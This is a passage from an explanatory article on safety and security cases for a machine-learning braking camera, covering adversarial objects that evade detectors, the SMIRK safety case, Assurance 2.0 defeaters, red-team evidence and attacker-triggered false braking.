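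Statements about what happens if an attack occurs also need no attack rate. Against an ideal 32-bit authentication tag, an attacker without the key who makes 1,000 attempts has at most about a one in 4.3 million chance of success. The braking detector's coverage is 60% for an unusual object picked at random and zero after a successful search. Multiplying either figure by an attack rate would also require knowing how many attackers of each kind there are.

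## How can a safety case argue about attacks outside the coverage figure?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the case for the braking camera relies only on a coverage figure, it addresses glare and dirt but not someone leaving a specially shaped cone on the road. The manufacturer can address such attacks in a separate security case or in the same argument as accidental failures. Where someone has proved a bound, a worst-case figure can also support part of the argument.

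### Separate cases with an interface

The car industry's rules already point towards having a cybersecurity case as well as a safety case. According to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to present a cybersecurity argument. In *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite use the safety case as a model for such an argument in connected vehicles, but they see significant differences between the two.

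If the safety and security cases are separate, security engineers can revise theirs whenever the threats change. They can also keep it confidential, which matters because a list of threats and countermeasures helps an attacker work out what remains unprotected.

The weak point is the interface between the safety and security cases. The safety team may assume that security measures keep attackers out, as IEC TR 63069 allows, while the security team protects only the car's networks and software. Both cases can then be sound even though neither covers the cone. To prevent this, the teams need a shared list of assumptions, including who guarantees each one and for how long. The security team might guarantee that nobody can alter an image between the lens and the detector, and state that it guarantees nothing about the scene in front of the lens. The safety team then knows that it must handle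 false scenes itself.

### One case for safety and security

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, start from an existing safety case and ask how security affects each claim. Their example is an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, with the top claim that the device delivers its service properly. Several of the supporting claims become harder to justify once attackers are possible:

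- **Supply.** The delivered device must be equivalent to the one that the assessors evaluated. Someone may now have tampered with it on the way.
- **Tools.** Engineers already have to show that their development tools are trustworthy. They now have to consider a tool that inserts malicious code or deliberately hides a finding.
- **The future.** Protection weakens as attackers improve, which may shorten the time for which the device is fit for use.

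The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, takes the same approach. It describes a safety case that ignores security as "incomplete and unconvincing". According to the code, attacks typically create no new hazards, but they can make plausible a hazard that engineers had dismissed as incredible. They can also defeat several safety barriers that engineers had treated as independent.

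A joint case for the braking camera requires someone to ask how an attacker could make the claim "the model detects obstacles" false. But a joint case is larger, needs revising more often and mixes public with confidential material. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) found little guidance on how to structure joint arguments, so it offers a framework for them. The review *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) found that methods for building security arguments do not cover how to check that the argument is complete, or how much confidence the evidence deserves. These gaps affect separate security cases too.

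Support for a single case is also narrower than it appears from the number of documents, because Bloomfield and Stroud helped write both the rail code and its counterpart for road vehicles, *PAS 11281:2018* (Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, 2018). Organisations such as Network Rail and Siemens Rail did review the rail code, though.

### A proved worst-case figure

An authentication tag on the link between the camera and the car's computer has a known probability of forgery. Safety engineers can use that number directly if the key stays secret and the receiver limits forgery attempts. Researchers who certify image detectors, or who prove that a processor withstands any single fault, are trying to make the same kind of argument possible for other components.

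Using a worst-case figure is the most convincing of the three approaches where it works, because the figure holds whatever the attacker does within the stated bound. But the certified floors for image detectors are low and cover only tiny changes, and nobody has proved anything comparable about shaped cones. A worst-case figure can therefore support individual claims in a safety case but can't replace the rest of the argument.

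A single argument seems best for the braking camera, because two separate teams could easily overlook false scenes. The detailed security evidence can still be kept in a confidential document that is revised on its own schedule.

### How the SMIRK safety case treats attack

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe was the first complete and open safety case for a machine learning component in a driver assistance system.

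When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the network finds a pedestrian and the autoencoder raises no alarm. An alarm therefore keeps SMIRK from braking, whereas in the braking example it makes the car slow down.

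SMIRK is designed this way because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that the system misses, but cannot counteract sudden braking for no reason. An earlier paper on the system, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), notes that such braking might lead to a rear-end collision.

Borg and colleagues' safety case does not cover deliberate attacks. They followed ISO 21448, which they describe as explicitly excluding attacks, so they gave security a low priority and left adversarial inputs to future work. They are open about this and claim no protection against an attacker, but their test results show where one might start.

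They tested the autoencoder on simple shapes such as cubes and cones. In the independent verification, it cut the number of false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972, out of 158,066. The system still met its requirements, because it missed pedestrians in 3.2% of images within 50 metres and the limit was 7%.

The results behind that average differed greatly between pedestrians. The verification images showed a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. According to the published counts, the construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. If he appeared in a third of the images at that range, as the test design suggests, the autoencoder rejected him about 8% of the time. Although nobody chose his clothes to cause these rejections, an attacker could deliberately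 dress to cause them.

SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that triggers the alarm once stays rejected whatever later frames show. The rule is reasonable in a simulator where only one object appears at a time. But an attacker would only need to make a pedestrian look odd in one early frame, rather than hide the pedestrian from the neural network. The driver would then be the only protection left.

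### An argument for the braking camera

The safety case for the braking example could begin with this coverage claim:

> The detector catches at least 88.8% of the dangerous inputs that arise by chance from glare, lens dirt and unusual objects, when these occur at the rates measured where the car is sold. This figure excludes inputs that someone has chosen or altered to evade the detector.

The 88.8% figure includes credit for detecting glare and dirt but none for unusual objects, which nobody can sample representatively. To support it, engineers need field records of how often each condition occurs, representative images of glare and dirt, and detection counts with confidence intervals. Changing the camera or entering a sunnier market would invalidate the claim until they measured again.

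Hodge and colleagues explain that safety claims for autonomous systems hold only within the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. Attacks can still happen within that domain, because an attacker can put a deliberately shaped cone on an approved road in perfect weather. The safety claim therefore needs a separate statement about attacks.

A separate claim covers attacks:

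> A person who deceives the camera cannot cause a serious collision at the speeds where the system is used, and the manufacturer will notice and stop repeated attempts.

The safety case gives the detector no numerical credit for these attacks, because no certificate or secret key supports a number. The case must also state which attackers it considers. NPSA suggests a scale with seven levels, from people who run tools they don't understand to states that tamper with supply chains. Engineers might estimate the risk from attackers up to a chosen level and rely on recovery measures beyond it. But the scale describes computer skills, which is misleading for the cone, because anyone can put a copy on the road once an expert has designed it. It is safer to assume that the attacker already has an object that evades the detector, and to ask what else would prevent a collision.

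*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method that suits this question. Engineers write down the counterarguments to each claim, known as defeaters, and must either answer them or openly accept them as remaining risks. The table applies this method to the claims that support the attack claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
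|---|---|---|
| **Access:** outsiders cannot alter images or the detector inside the car | Authenticated links, signed software, tests by outside attackers | A stolen key or a way around the signature check |
| **Consequences:** at up to 50 km/h, the car can stop without the camera | Braking tests with the camera and detector switched off | Radar that notices the obstacle too late |
| **Independent sensing:** objects that deceive the camera still show up on radar | Tests with objects designed to deceive both | One object that does deceive both |
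| **Adaptive testing:** a named team with full access found no evading object that remains unfixed | The team's methods, budget and attack code | Any later success |
| **Monitoring:** the manufacturer notices missed obstacles within a week | Drills with staged incidents | Attacks that leave no trace in the logs |
| **Updates:** most cars receive a tested fix within 30 days | A timed exercise on real cars | Cars that stay offline, or a fix that misses the same object |

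The claim about consequences can include numbers without any estimate of the attacker's skill. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Ignoring reaction time, a car braking at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 13.8 metres. If the radar reliably detects obstacles 15 metres away, the car stops in time whatever the camera's model outputs. From 60 km/h, the car needs 19.8 metres and would hit the obstacle at about 30 km/h.

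This calculation requires a design change, because the radar in the original example takes over only after an alarm. The radar has to be able to brake the car at all times, even though this will cause some additional false braking.

Monitoring needs a similar change because a successful evasion produces no alarm to record. The car should log every case in which the radar finds an obstacle and the camera does not. Fixes still take time. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year and a fix takes 30 days, they will drive about 33 million hours with a known weakness. The independent radar and the limits on speed have to protect people during that time.

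### What a failed attack shows

If a team of experts spends six months with full access to the detector and finds no object that evades it, the result doesn't put an upper limit on the detector's failure rate against future attackers. Engineers often calculate such a limit for random faults after a long test without a failure. That calculation works because the faults in operation come from the same distribution as the faults in the test, whereas a future attacker's ideas don't come from the same distribution as the test team's.

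Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that a usable object exists. Let $f$ be the probability that the team would find one if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that such an object exists is

$$\frac{p(1-f)}{1-pf}.$$

If $p$ is 90%, which seems fair given the record of published detectors, and $f$ is 50%, the probability that a weakness exists after the team finds none is 82%. If the team had a 90% chance of finding an existing weakness, that probability would still be 47%.

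Nobody knows $f$ for a real team. The manufacturer could estimate it by planting weaknesses in other detectors and counting how many the team finds, but planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. Another six months with the same methods might add little, since the team would probably overlook the same weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner beat the hardest of their ten detectors only after they changed their approach.

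The test therefore supports the claim that this team, with this access, these methods and this budget, had found no evading object by this date. This result rules out some easy attacks and helps the manufacturer decide when to test again. It does not establish how much effort the next attacker will need, because that person may have a better idea or better tools. However, one successful attack would refute a claim that no evading object exists.

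### Alarms that an attacker wants

An attacker can also cause harm by triggering the detector's alarm. According to guidance from the University of York, someone who feeds false data to an autonomous vehicle could set off its emergency brake when they choose, such as while it is in the middle of a junction.

Averages are misleading here too. Suppose a sudden slowdown leads to a collision after one in 100,000 accidental false alarms, but after one in 100 when a lorry is following closely. An attacker who waits for a lorry makes each false alarm 1,000 times as likely to cause a collision. The safety case therefore needs a claim that the car's reaction is tolerable whenever the alarm sounds. The car might slow down gently while the radar can still trigger hard braking, and the engineers would test this with traffic close behind. An attack that triggers the alarm and blinds the radar at the same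 time would defeat the claim.

The designer could make the car ignore the detector after three alarms in a minute. An attacker could then trigger three false alarms before presenting the real danger. NPSA describes a similar conflict in a train that automatically calls the emergency services after a crash. A low threshold for calling makes help more likely to come, but lets attackers flood the service with false calls. Blocking unknown callers reduces the flooding but may block a genuine call. The designer would probably do better to have the car keep driving slowly on radar after repeated alarms, and accept that an attacker can cause delays.

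### Updates and newly published attacks

If an attack works, the manufacturer will probably retrain the detector, which can undermine the coverage claim. Suppose the new version catches the attacker's cone but detects only 95% of glare instead of 99%. Missed glare rises from 0.6 to 3 cases per million hours, and the defensible coverage falls from 88.8% to 86.4%. An update that leaves the detector unchanged can also matter, because a security check that delays each image by 50 milliseconds adds 0.8 metres to the stopping distance at 60 km/h.

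These effects are easy to miss, so *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes a way to automatically highlight some of the parts of a safety case that a change affects. Re-testing takes time, and the known weakness stays open until the fix is released. NPSA recommends having enough staff to review safety cases so that the reviews don't unduly delay security patches. The manufacturer can also prepare by keeping a fixed set of glare and dirt images to run on every new version, and by making keys replaceable without changing the detector. If a full re-test would take weeks, the manufacturer could lower the system's maximum speed until it is finished.

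Engineers should reopen the safety case as soon as a new attack is published, without waiting for the next scheduled review. The rail code gives the example of a new tool that lets less capable people carry out attacks that used to require experts. The engineers should assume the attack works on their car until they have tested it, and review the claims it could defeat. The coverage claim will usually still hold, because it excludes inputs chosen by an attacker. It would need revision if the object used in the attack became common by accident, for instance if a pattern that confuses the camera became fashionable on clothing.

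According to Chen and colleagues, Assurance 2.0 aims for confidence so strong that no credible new information would overturn the verdict. A safety case cannot achieve that confidence for an unproved detector facing an attacker, because any new paper might contain such information.

### Does zero credit discourage useful detectors?

If a detector gets no credit against attacks, a manufacturer under pressure to cut costs may leave it out, even though detectors can prevent many ordinary errors. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested three networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Discarding the labels that looked most unusual greatly reduced the error rate, even on images from datasets not used in training, though it left more of each image unlabelled.

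The objection is weak for a detector like this, because even with zero credit against attacks, it still earns credit for accidental inputs. In the braking example, it catches 88.8 dangerous inputs per million hours from glare and dirt alone.

Crediting a detector with more than the evidence supports could also lead a manufacturer to leave out better protection. If it assumes that the detector's ordinary 94.8% also holds against attacks, it may decide that the car doesn't need a radar that can brake on its own. The car would then have no other defence against an attacker's object that evades the detector.

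The objection is stronger for a detector built only to catch adversarial inputs, because it earns no coverage credit. Such a detector may still stop people who copy old attacks and make others work harder. Regulators or customers could require one, along with adaptive testing, without assigning it a percentage, just as insurers ask for door locks without knowing what share of burglars each lock will stop. A manufacturer that wants a coverage figure can still get one with a certificate or a key.

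Any such requirement should also count what the detector costs when there is no attack, such as the pedestrians that SMIRK's autoencoder wrongly rejected.
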